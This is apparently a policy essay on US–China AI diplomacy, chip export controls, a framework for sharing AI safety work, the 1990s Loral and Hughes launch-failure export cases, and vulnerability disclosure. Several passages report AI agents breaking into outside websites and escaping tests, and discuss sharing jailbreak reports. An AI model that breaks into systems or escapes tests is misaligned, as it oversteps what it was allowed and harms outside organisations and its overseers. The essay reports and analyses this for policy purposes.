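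Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, had identified the general problem two months before the order. They describe three obstacles to cooperation:

- US policy is unpredictable, and European leaders fear that any part of it could change in a deal with China.
- EU members disagree about how far to treat China as a threat, so Washington has no single European position to work with.
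- Washington gives its allies' interests too little weight. The Trump administration in particular sees allies as "export destinations" more than as partners.

Their evidence comes mostly from controls on chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule treated Poland, Greece, Portugal and the Baltic states more strictly than other EU members, although these countries had strongly supported American security policy. Access to models for testing is different because an institute needs an account and perhaps a secure room, not a shipment of hardware. But the June order supports the points about unpredictability and allies' interests, because it cut off close allies without notice and restored American institutions' access first. In August, five Democratic senators raised the same concern as RUSI about a shift to Chinese models.

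Calcara and Meyers do not expect a grand agreement on AI. They recommend regular talks to avoid surprises, joint planning for possible crises, and more contact between governments and companies, starting in areas where European and American interests are closer, such as older types of chip. These proposals are sensible, but talks between diplomats would have helped UK AISI in June only if the Commerce officials who drafted the letter had taken part. A standing exemption for named allied institutes in any future order would be more useful for testing. Commerce could grant one, as it did for American institutions on 26 June.

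## The United States and China: AI talks alongside chip controls

China is not in the network in which American and allied institutes compare their tests, so the United States has to discuss AI risk with China separately. It has done so since 2023, mostly at summits or in talks between senior officials, while trying to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Critics say the chip controls have blocked cooperation on safety. Sceptics about cooperation fear that China would use it to catch up.

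### Official talks since 2023

AI first became a summit topic in 2023, when President Joe Biden met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two governments held a meeting dedicated to AI in Geneva in May 2024 and planned more. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues add that the leaders agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, but a Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, mentions only the pledge about the decision. Keeping AI out of command systems would be a much larger promise, because an AI system that warns of incoming missiles can heavily influence the decision even when a human makes it.

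The plans made in Geneva seem to have lapsed. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, counts talks in September 2026 as the first AI dialogue between the two countries. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met a team led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (LB.ua, *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ*, 2026).

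Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and the White House announced a channel for calming serious AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would tell the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

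In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the US government's international broadcaster, VOA, experts disagree about when a country should use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an OpenAI agent entered a Chinese health statistics portal, as one did in Australia, Triolo's trigger would require a warning, but Chan's probably would not.

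Triolo also points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal requirement that they do so. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach 29 days before it told Australia. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have helped during those 29 days unless OpenAI had told the US government.

### American and Chinese accounts

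The two governments use different names for their dialogue. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and says both leaders agreed to that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) gives the Chinese name as the China–US AI dialogue. Caixin otherwise describes the September agreement much as the White House does, with an incident channel and an exchange on risks and benefits.

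The American and Chinese accounts of the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ in substance. Bessent said on American television that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the main achievements of the trip. In the account from China's state news agency, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but he did not mention weapons.

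Bessent's version would extend the 2024 pledge from nuclear weapons to other military operations. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put it in a written statement. Nobody has said what makes a military action "major", or whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. A promise this vague places very few limits on either military. The Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, and the Pentagon announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

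Trump described a wider agreement. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". In Shenzhen he had also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Chinese account contains no commitment to joint rules.

### The exchange due by November

Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists four aims that Bessent set out for the dialogue before he left for Shenzhen: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up a direct line for warnings about serious incidents. A week later, the governments had still not said who would staff the line or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

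The Taiwanese report gives 27 November as the date of the next round, and on 24 November Caixin still described the meeting as due that month. Whether officials met on the 27th is unconfirmed, and no result is known. If they postponed the meeting, they may not have considered themselves late, because the Taiwanese report says they had agreed to meet by the end of the year. The White House could also count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. The summit's only known result on AI was the leaders' unwritten understanding about human control. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

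### Chip controls and the Nvidia affair

AI developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train and run their models, and the American company Nvidia sells most of the best ones. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, officials later changed the performance thresholds, added Chinese companies across the chip supply chain to the Entity List and issued the AI Diffusion Rule. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules.

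Trump then loosened the controls. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, his administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. Of these, 150,000 were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own chips.

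Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to restrict this. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

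By then the controls had become a domestic scandal. The New York Times reported on 29 October that US intelligence officials considered a woman close to Huang to be a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips. Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November and resigned four days later. Nvidia's board had reinstated him by 23 November, after Trump and Vice-President J.D. Vance pressed its directors to do so. On 23 November, Commerce also added Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia to the Entity List.

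The affair gave both parties in Congress a reason to tighten the controls. Lawmakers have drafted language for the annual defence bill that draws on four chip bills. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The Remote Access Security Act would leave the details of remote access to the Commerce Department. Supporters want a ban in law largely because Trump would find it harder to relax in a deal with Xi.

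### Did the controls stop safety talks?

The Cairo Review essay argues that American policy has blocked progress towards international rules for safe AI, because such rules cannot work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. The dates do not support a strong version of this claim.

| Date | Talks | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | | First broad controls on China |
| 2023 | AI becomes a topic at a Biden–Xi summit | |
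| May 2024 | Geneva meeting | |
| November 2024 | Pledge on human control of nuclear weapons | |
| April 2025 | | Ban on H20 sales |
| December 2025 | | Permission for H200 sales |
| September 2026 | Incident channel and dialogue announced | |
| 16 November 2026 | | Interim rule on overseas data centres |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Interim rule takes effect |

All the official talks took place after the controls had begun. If the controls had stopped talks, we would expect Beijing to have cancelled a meeting and blamed them. Beijing had a clear opportunity in November, when a new restriction came into force on the day of the summit, but the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The essay itself also credits the British-led process, which began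 with the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, with 18 months of progress while the controls were in force.

The apparent gap in official talks between late 2024 and September 2026 fits the essay's argument better, because the H20 ban fell within it. But so did a change of president, and the talks did not resume when Trump allowed H200 sales. They resumed after AI agents had broken into outside companies and governments, which seems a likelier reason for resuming them.

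The controls may still have limited what the two sides can discuss. So far they have agreed on statements of principle and a warning line, neither of which requires them to show each other a model or a data centre. Bucknall and colleagues say the chip controls have affected cooperation on AI, but they don't separate this effect from that of the wider military rivalry. The two governments might have been just as guarded without the controls.

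There is better evidence that diplomacy has delayed controls. Trump said on 16 November, when asked about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, that he did not want "to insult China just before you get there". American media reported that he had put off tougher limits. But he let the rule on data centres go ahead, and The Straits Times reports that Bessent's Treasury and the State Department had helped to draft it. Bessent was leading the AI talks while his department worked on the restrictions, so the administration evidently did not see the two as alternatives.

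The AI talks depend more on trade. Bessent and He are also the main trade negotiators, and officials prepared the November round within the trade consultations. This gives the talks attention from senior officials that a separate technical group might never get. But a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could also end them, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### A framework for choosing what to share

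Bucknall and colleagues propose judging cooperation by its subject. They use "cooperation" to cover both coordination, in which parties pursue a common goal separately (such as through a joint declaration), and collaboration, in which they work on it together (such as by jointly testing a model). Rivals may want to cooperate when no country can manage a danger alone, when the leader gains by sharing a safety measure, when more openness would prevent an accidental conflict, or when a project is too expensive for one country.

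They then identify four ways in which cooperation on AI safety could harm a participant:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings train a model to give better answers, makes a model safer and also a better product.
- It could help the rival more than oneself, through the results or through access to knowledge and equipment.
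- It could reveal secrets about something other than AI. Two countries cannot study the danger of AI attacks on power grids in much detail without discussing the weaknesses of their own grids.
- It could give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

The paper applies these risks to four areas of research. The table condenses its reasoning.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Other secrets | Chance to do damage |
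|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely, since most only check claims already made | Avoidable if both sides already know the facts they check | Inspectors may learn about chips or security systems | A back door could let a country fake compliance |
| Protocols and good practice | Minimal, since they write down existing knowledge | Minimal for the same reason | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | No access to AI systems, but states may skew standards in their own favour |
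| Infrastructure, such as software tools and computing centres | Possible, because general tools have many uses | Possible, but partners could notice misuse of a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | High, through misuse of computing power or hidden back doors |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, when developers train models to pass a test | High for techniques that draw out a model's full ability | High for cyberattacks, low for false or biased answers | Low for shared questions, higher for joint tests on real models |

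The authors think rivals can cooperate more easily on verification methods and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They do not rank the areas within each pair or advise rivals to avoid the harder two. For example, two countries can safely share evaluation software such as UK AISI's Inspect, because it runs tests without specifying which dangerous abilities to test for.

This approach is more useful than arguing about cooperation with China in general, but it has limits. The paper deliberately leaves out the benefits of cooperation, so an area can score well because it achieves little. A vague protocol, for example, is very safe to share. None of the paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and it deals mostly with the risks that a leading country faces. A Chinese official might worry more about revealing to foreigners how far behind, or ahead, a Chinese laboratory is.

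### Verification, test protocols and a jailbreak

If the United States and China worked together on a way to prove how much computing power a laboratory had used to train a model, developing the method would probably not improve anyone's AI. The hardware would be the difficult part, because building a meter into a chip requires detailed knowledge of the chip. One proposal is to use devices that work with any chip and to develop the software in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a back door.

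American chip controls add a difficulty that the framework does not cover. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, to help enforce the export rules. A Chinese laboratory could reasonably suspect that a joint verification device would also be used to enforce them. Proposals for a shared international computing centre conflict more directly with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips.

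Bessent wants to share good practice in testing, some of which is easier to share than the rest. The two countries could safely agree on a protocol for running each test several times, reporting how much the scores vary, and checking whether the model saw the questions during training. Explaining how testers get a model to perform at its best would be riskier, because a technique that reveals a dangerous skill in a test may also help a rival use that skill. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers have since put the instruction into some of their products. A precise test for a dangerous skill would also let a rival measure its progress in developing that skill.

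Bucknall and colleagues recommend agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and on who should learn what about it, though they do not discuss jailbreak reports specifically. A format for such reports would be a protocol and carry little risk, but sharing the contents of a particular report could be riskier. If an American laboratory found a prompt that made its own model write attack code and told a Chinese competitor, the competitor could use the prompt until the laboratory fixed the flaw, but could do nothing to fix it.

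The answer changes if the prompt also works on a Chinese model. Only the Chinese developer can then repair its service, and American users may be among the victims if it doesn't. But if the model's weights are public, the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. A sensible report would first tell the developer which model is affected and how serious the flaw is. Once the American laboratory had repaired its own model, it could send the prompt without the attack code. It would still have to check the export rules, because the framework is for deciding whether sharing is wise, not whether it is legal.

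### Researchers outside government

In what diplomats call track-II dialogues, academics can discuss subjects that officials cannot yet negotiate, without committing their governments to anything. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Western and Chinese scientists, who publish joint statements. At a meeting in Venice they proposed joint research on verification methods, which is one reason Bucknall and colleagues examined that subject. The United States and China were also among the 30 countries that, with the EU and the UN, took part in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* of May 2024, a review of existing research.

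China presented a network of safety organisations, its counterpart to the Western AI institutes, at the Paris summit in February 2025. A Cairo Review essay by an attendee of a closed meeting there describes the network's work on testing models and reducing fraud as advanced. A research body under China's industry ministry has also published voluntary safety commitments, and 17 Chinese companies were in the first group to sign.

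American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most common home of American researchers' foreign co-authors, and remained so through the end of Bucknall and colleagues' data. Americans still wrote a large majority of their safety papers without foreign co-authors.

These figures cannot show whether the chip controls reduced joint work. They leave out 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete, so they stop at about the time the controls began. They also count a paper once for each foreign country among its authors. Joint papers are already close to public, so even a large number of them would reveal little about whether laboratories exchange warnings in private.

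### Limits on researchers and data

American researchers who want to work with Chinese colleagues have to check sanctions lists and export rules, and universities often ask them to look into a partner's military links. Chinese researchers also face restrictions at home. For example, their science association refuses to count papers from the 2026 NeurIPS conference. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information.

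China also restricts sending data abroad. Its Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to get official approval before they give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency, and "important data" is subject to separate export controls. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to send test records abroad would have to find out whether they counted as important data. American laboratories face a similar classification problem under the EAR.

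Model weights are the hardest subject. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, argues that China cannot accept any agreement whose verification would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. This matters less for the many Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, but the objection would still apply to unreleased models and to how a laboratory trained any model. American companies also keep this information confidential, and many of them would object too.

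### The case against cooperation

Sceptics' first concern is that cooperation will leak capabilities. Western joint ventures considerably strengthened China's technology industry, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and training techniques developed for safety have made models more useful. Choosing subjects carefully addresses this concern well for protocols and much work on verification, but less well for evaluations, where the most useful knowledge is often the most sensitive. Knowledge has also flowed in both directions. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, a way of building much deeper neural networks, and developers around the world benefited.

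Another fear is that China will use talks to gain time. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Beijing should "negotiate night and day" to prevent more export controls, and Trump's reported delay suggests that negotiating can work. However, China's foreign ministry rejected the American laboratories' calls for a slowdown in September and warned against spreading panic, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). If China mainly wanted to catch up, it would have had some reason to welcome those calls, though it may have expected any slowdown to bind Chinese laboratories as well.

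Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more moderate. He thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still considers talks worthwhile for building confidence and helping each government understand the risks. The incident channel fits within these limits because a warning that an agent has escaped reveals little about how to build one, and it is useful to the recipient even if the sender is also using the talks to buy time.

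### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House doubts that governments will agree on much until something goes badly wrong. It argues that a durable system may emerge only when doing nothing clearly causes more political harm than coordinating. The United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty, and China will not open its laboratories to inspectors. The UN works by consensus, which tends to weaken any text. Regulators lack the money and expertise to check what companies tell them, and governments disagree on the facts about what AI can do.

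The events of 2026 partly support this view. American officials proposed the incident channel only after AI agents had attacked outside organisations, and Triolo uses this kind of break-in as his example of when to use the channel. But these incidents were modest by Chatham House's standard, and they were enough to restart talks that it had described as at a standstill. The talks have produced nothing detailed or durable so far, so they don't refute Chatham House's main claim.

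A crisis would also be a poor time to start talking. Officials who had never spoken to each other would have to decide within hours whether an attack by an AI agent was an accident, and each government would have reasons to conceal what it knew. Kelly and colleagues argue that governments should make a habit of talking before then. This is compatible with Chatham House's view that governments will not bind themselves until they are frightened. What they could agree on during a crisis would depend heavily on whether they had already settled who answers the hotline and what a warning should contain.

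## Satellite launch failures in China and the penalties for sharing their causes

An explanation of why a machine failed can teach the recipient to build a better one, unlike a bare warning about an incident. In the 1990s, American satellite makers helped Chinese engineers find out why Chinese rockets had crashed with American satellites on board, because the companies wanted launches to continue. The US government concluded that the companies had given unlicensed help to a country whose missiles used similar technology, and the two main settlements totalled $52 million.

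### Three crashes and the insurers

The state-owned China Great Wall Industry Corporation sold launches on Long March rockets for much less than Arianespace, its European competitor. It lost two satellites built by Hughes, Optus B2 in December 1992 and Apstar 2 in January 1995. On 15 February 1996 it lost Intelsat 708, built by Space Systems/Loral. The rocket tipped over before clearing the launch tower and hit a hillside 22 seconds into the flight, destroying a nearby village. Chinese reports put the death toll at six, while other accounts estimated 100.

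Most of what is publicly known about the inquiries comes from *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China* (1999), the report of a House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a Republican. The committee was investigating the companies, so the letters and minutes it quotes are better evidence than its conclusions.

Insurers had already paid almost $500 million for Chinese launch failures, and Intelsat had insured its satellite for $204.7 million. The insurers were now covering Apstar 1A, which was due to fly on another Long March. According to the committee's chapter on insurance, a broker complained that the Chinese panels investigating the crash were all closely tied to Chinese industry. The underwriters wanted China to set up an independent review, as Arianespace normally does after a failure. French underwriters preferred retired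 rocket experts with no current job in the industry as reviewers. One insurer threatened to withdraw from Apstar 1A unless an independent party reviewed the findings.

In April 1996 Great Wall asked Wah Lim, a senior vice-president at Loral, to lead the review. He recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and Daimler-Benz Aerospace, and retired experts from three other organisations. Loral had its own interest in the findings because it had to decide by 10 May whether to launch another of its satellites on a Chinese rocket.

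### What the companies told Chinese engineers

The lost rocket steered by an inertial platform, a device in pivoting frames that tracks which way is up. Chinese investigators thought that a wire to the inner frame's motor had broken and then repeatedly lost and regained contact, which would explain why the rocket swerved three times.

According to the committee's chapter on Intelsat 708, the reviewers thought it unlikely that a broken wire would keep reconnecting. They also objected that the Chinese simulation reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight, and that nobody had explained why a sensor on a different frame, the follow-up frame, had given a flat reading throughout. They argued that a single permanent break, possibly somewhere else in the platform, was a simpler explanation.

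Their preliminary report ran to about 200 pages. It recommended that Great Wall explain the whole flight mathematically and then repeat it in a simulation with real hardware. It also recommended stricter quality control, tougher electronics tests, backup components and better launch-site safety. Ten days after receiving it, Chinese engineers began testing the follow-up frame. Within about a month they had traced the failure to deteriorated gold-aluminium joints in one of its amplifiers.

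The Defense Department concluded that the reviewers had very likely led China to the cause. A later interagency team said only that they might have helped China find it sooner. The committee's chronology supports the more cautious view. In March, before the review began, Great Wall had listed an open circuit in the follow-up frame as one of four possible causes, but it had ruled this out by mid-April. The reviewers did what outside accident reviewers are meant to do and persuaded it to reconsider a cause it had ruled out too early. Loral went further and denied that any of China's improvements resulted from its work, which is hard to accept because the 44 corrective actions China announced in April 1997 addressed all the reviewers' recommendations.

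The Hughes inquiries had concerned the fairing, the nose cone that protects a satellite during launch. According to the committee's chapter on Hughes, the company's engineers suspected in January 1993 that the fairing had collapsed and crushed Optus B2, but the rocket's Chinese designer refused to accept this. Bansang Lee, who dealt with China for Hughes, advised his superiors that a fight would hurt sales and it would be better to "let our Chinese friends off the hook". In August 1993 the two companies announced that they had found no design flaws, and Hughes later agreed not to bring up the fairing with the insurers of its next satellite.

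Chinese engineers added rivets to the fairing but did not reinforce it as Hughes had recommended. Apstar 2 was then lost in the same way. Hughes's chief technologist said the satellite would have reached orbit if China had made all the changes he suggested. Export law forbade much of this advice, but the companies had other reasons for keeping the suspected cause from insurers. Both wanted to protect their sales, and the Chinese side also wanted to avoid admitting fault.

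### Accident inquiry or defence service?

The companies saw this as an accident inquiry. They were customers, China supplied the data about its own rocket, and no insurer would cover the next launch without an explanation of the failure. Loral's president said he had let Lim take part because of serious safety problems at the launch site.

The US government considered what the recipient could do with Loral's help. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on military exports, helping a foreigner to design, repair or modify a rocket is a "defense service" and needs a licence. Loral had licences to discuss and launch Intelsat 708, but they did not cover a failure investigation. Two newer licences it received for other satellites, in January and February 1996, specifically excluded failure analysis.

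Loral's technology control manager told the reviewers at their first meeting that they had no licence, but he mistakenly thought they could still ask questions, accept or reject the Chinese conclusions and discuss public information. Expert guidance can be a defence service even if every fact in it is public, so asking a Chinese engineer why a sensor reading was flat could count as an export. Giving a foreigner an encyclopaedia article needs no licence, but an experienced engineer who hands over the same article during technical talks may need one.

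Loral's conduct looks more like carelessness than a plan to evade the law. On 11 April an outside member of its security committee advised showing any report to the State Department before China saw it, but nobody told Lim. On 10 May Loral's general counsel and its export control manager agreed to hold the report back, but the review's secretary faxed it to Beijing the same day. A Defense Department analyst found out from an article in the trade newspaper *Space News*. Still, Loral's managers knew they had no licence, and several of them had recently discussed the limits on failure analysis with the State Department.

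Hughes had obtained approval for its Apstar 2 reports, but from the wrong department. A Commerce official cleared them for China in 1995 because he assumed that the fairing was part of the satellite, a mistake he later admitted. Hughes's export specialist knew that advice on improving the rocket needed a State Department licence. The Space Review reports that Commerce reviewed an analysis of both the 1995 and 1996 failures, but according to the committee, no US official saw Loral's report before China did.

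At a U.S. State Department briefing in January 2003, a reporter asked what was wrong with giving insurers the information they wanted. The spokesman, Richard Boucher, answered that the companies were bound by their licences and by a US–China agreement on launch technology (*State Department Daily Press Briefing*, 2003). His answer settles the legal question but doesn't explain how insurers could get the information. Loral could have applied for a licence to share it, but the Defense Department said in 1996 that it would have recommended refusing one.

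### Why the diagnosis could help missiles

A satellite launcher and a long-range ballistic missile must both carry a payload through the atmosphere without shaking it apart or going off course. A nose cone that protects a satellite does the same job as a shroud that protects several nuclear warheads. Engineers use the same kind of calculation to work out how much vibration either payload must survive.

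Learning to test every explanation against all the flight data helps a missile programme with any later failure, whereas knowing that one batch of amplifiers had weak joints helps only with rockets that use them. The interagency team worried most about China learning the general method. It thought the guidance system was an unlikely choice for China's future intercontinental missiles. The Cox Committee disagreed, judging that China could adapt the system for a new mobile missile, though it conceded that engineers would have to make it more rugged and would probably prefer a better system if they had one.

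Agencies also disagreed about the harm. The CIA told the State Department in June 1996 that Loral's report revealed no significant missile technology. The Defense Department concluded that August that the report could do moderate harm, and in May 1997 that improvements to Chinese missiles were likely. The State Department thought the information could significantly improve the rocket's guidance system. In Hughes's case, officials agreed that any benefit would be to reliability, not range or accuracy. More reliable missiles would still be a military gain, but nobody showed that China had used the advice in a missile.

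### The Cox Committee and its critics

The House set up the committee in June 1998 to examine satellite launches in China. In October it extended the investigation to suspected espionage at American nuclear weapons laboratories, according to *The Cox Committee Report*, an assessment from Stanford University. The members approved their report unanimously in December, and a declassified version came out in May 1999. By then the launches had become a political issue. The Washington Times (2002) reports that critics said the Clinton administration's export policy towards China had damaged national security.

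The Stanford scholars judged that the committee got some important facts wrong and drew several conclusions that its evidence did not justify. The Chinese government published its own reply in July 1999, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces (FAS, 1999). The reply defended the joint vibration calculations as common practice in commercial launches and argued that the simplified model a satellite maker supplies does not reveal the satellite's real structure. That may be true, but the American complaint was about what China had learned about its own rockets.

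The committee used faxes, minutes and testimony to establish who sent what to China and which licences they lacked. Its claims about missiles depend much more on what China "could" have done. China reported 28 successful launches in a row between the failures and October 2003, so its rockets became more reliable. It is impossible to tell from the record how much American advice contributed, because China made many changes at once.

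### The settlements

Loral settled in January 2002 for $20 million. Under the U.S. State Department's *Consent Agreement Between U.S. Department of State and Space Systems/Loral, Inc*, the company agreed to pay $14 million over seven years and spend the other $6 million on export compliance, with credit for $2 million it had already invested. It neither admitted nor denied the charges, but it accepted that ITAR can control help even when it is based entirely on public information. It also had to appoint an outside official to oversee its dealings with China. The U.S. Customs Service's *Customs Service Probe Hits Loral With $20 Million Fine* (2002) called the fine the largest an American company had paid under the Arms Export Control Act. Loral said the Justice Department had dropped its investigation, according to Aviation Week's *Loral Space&Communications paid a $14-million civil fine*.

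Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000, settled 123 charges for $32 million in March 2003. SpaceNews reports that $20 million was cash and $12 million was for compliance, of which the companies had already spent $4 million. Hughes paid $15 million of the cash and Boeing paid $5 million, according to Satellite Today's *Export Missteps Spur Reforms* (2003). The charges also covered other satellite matters, so the $32 million was not a penalty for the two failure inquiries alone. In 2000, Lockheed Martin had agreed to pay $13 million over a 1994 assessment of a Chinese rocket motor, according to the Arms Control Association.

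Space Systems/Loral had annual sales of about $1.4 billion in the late 1990s, so it could afford the fine. Losing its Chinese business may have hurt more. From December 1998, the State Department did not let the company export to China anything on the Munitions List, the list of items that ITAR controls.

### The Munitions List and lost sales

Congress put all commercial satellites back on the Munitions List in a defence act of October 1998, and the change took effect the following March. The Commerce Department had licensed some of them since the early 1990s. The act and the Cox Committee's report came out of the same controversy, but the report cannot have caused the change because the committee had not finished it when the act passed.

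The list also covered satellite parts, so a European satellite with a single listed American component needed US permission before it could go to China. The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose space business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, therefore developed satellites intended to contain no such components, and China launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. The design turned out to rely on some controlled American parts after all. In 2013 Aeroflex, an American electronics supplier, agreed to an $8 million penalty for exporting controlled parts without a licence, and Thales Alenia gave up the product line.

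In 2008 *The Economist* reported that the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing had fallen from 83 per cent in 1999 to 50 per cent. Export law cannot explain the whole fall. Operators around the world order only a few dozen large satellites a year, so a handful of contracts can move the share by ten points, and the size of the fall depends on the starting year. The telecommunications crash of the early 2000s also cut orders, while European manufacturers merged and improved their products. In a 2007 survey by the US Air Force and the Commerce Department, American space companies blamed export controls for roughly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales, though this was their own estimate and they had an interest in looser rules. European sales to China are the clearest effect of the controls, because American companies could not compete for them.

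The Defense and State Departments told Congress in April 2012 that most commercial satellites could safely return to Commerce Department control. A law signed in January 2013 allowed this but kept the ban on sending satellites to China, including for launch. Under the new rules, which took effect in 2014, the State Department still controlled help with analysing launch failures, even for satellites that Commerce now licensed.

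### How far the comparison with AI goes

Failure analysis is hard to classify as safety information because a single report can contain advice that varies widely in military value. Loral's advice on launch-site safety could have protected villagers and would have done little to improve a missile. Its advice on simulating the flight could have helped both to protect villagers and to improve missiles. A licence could have let Loral share the safety advice but not the rest, but Loral never asked for one. A laboratory explaining why its agents escaped from a test could similarly tell a foreign company which flaw the agents had used without describing how it had trained them.

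The comparison is weaker for jailbreaks. Repairing a rocket makes it a better missile, whereas repairing a safeguard makes a model refuse more requests. Attackers can also use a jailbreak that hasn't been fixed, but nobody could use a weak joint in a Chinese amplifier as a weapon. The Amazon finding that preceded the June 2026 export order also concerned an American model and went to its American maker and the US government, so it gave foreign engineers no technical knowledge.

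China had to accept outside reviewers because insurers could refuse to cover its next launch. OpenAI had more control over the investigators it admitted after the Hugging Face attack, and it could limit what they examined because it did not need an outsider's approval to release its next model.

If the US government moved frontier AI from the Export Administration Regulations to the Munitions List, the change would matter most to researchers. An American researcher could still publish a method for resisting jailbreaks, but she might need a licence to help a colleague in Shanghai apply it.

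## Software vulnerability reports under export control and Chinese disclosure law

Software companies receive reports of faults in their products every day, often from strangers abroad, whereas satellite makers had to discuss a rocket failure with foreign engineers only a few times in a decade. Most of these fault reports would help an attacker until the company fixes the fault. In 2013 a group of governments agreed on an export control that unintentionally covered much of this exchange. Since 2021, Chinese law has given the Chinese government early access to some of the reports.

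### How someone reports a flaw

Researchers and software makers follow a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Log4j, the logging software whose 2021 flaw Anthropic uses as an example in its jailbreak scale, is a good illustration:

1. Discovery. Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, found that attackers could use Log4j to take control of other people's computers.
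2. Private notice. He told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit behind Log4j, on 24 November, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*.
3. Demonstration. The finder normally shows that the flaw is real, often with a proof of concept, a short program that exploits it. The maker uses this to reproduce the fault and later to check the repair.
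4. Repair. Log4j's developers released a patch by 6 December, as Asia Financial recounts.
5. Publication. The flaw became public several days later, which told users why they had to install the patch.

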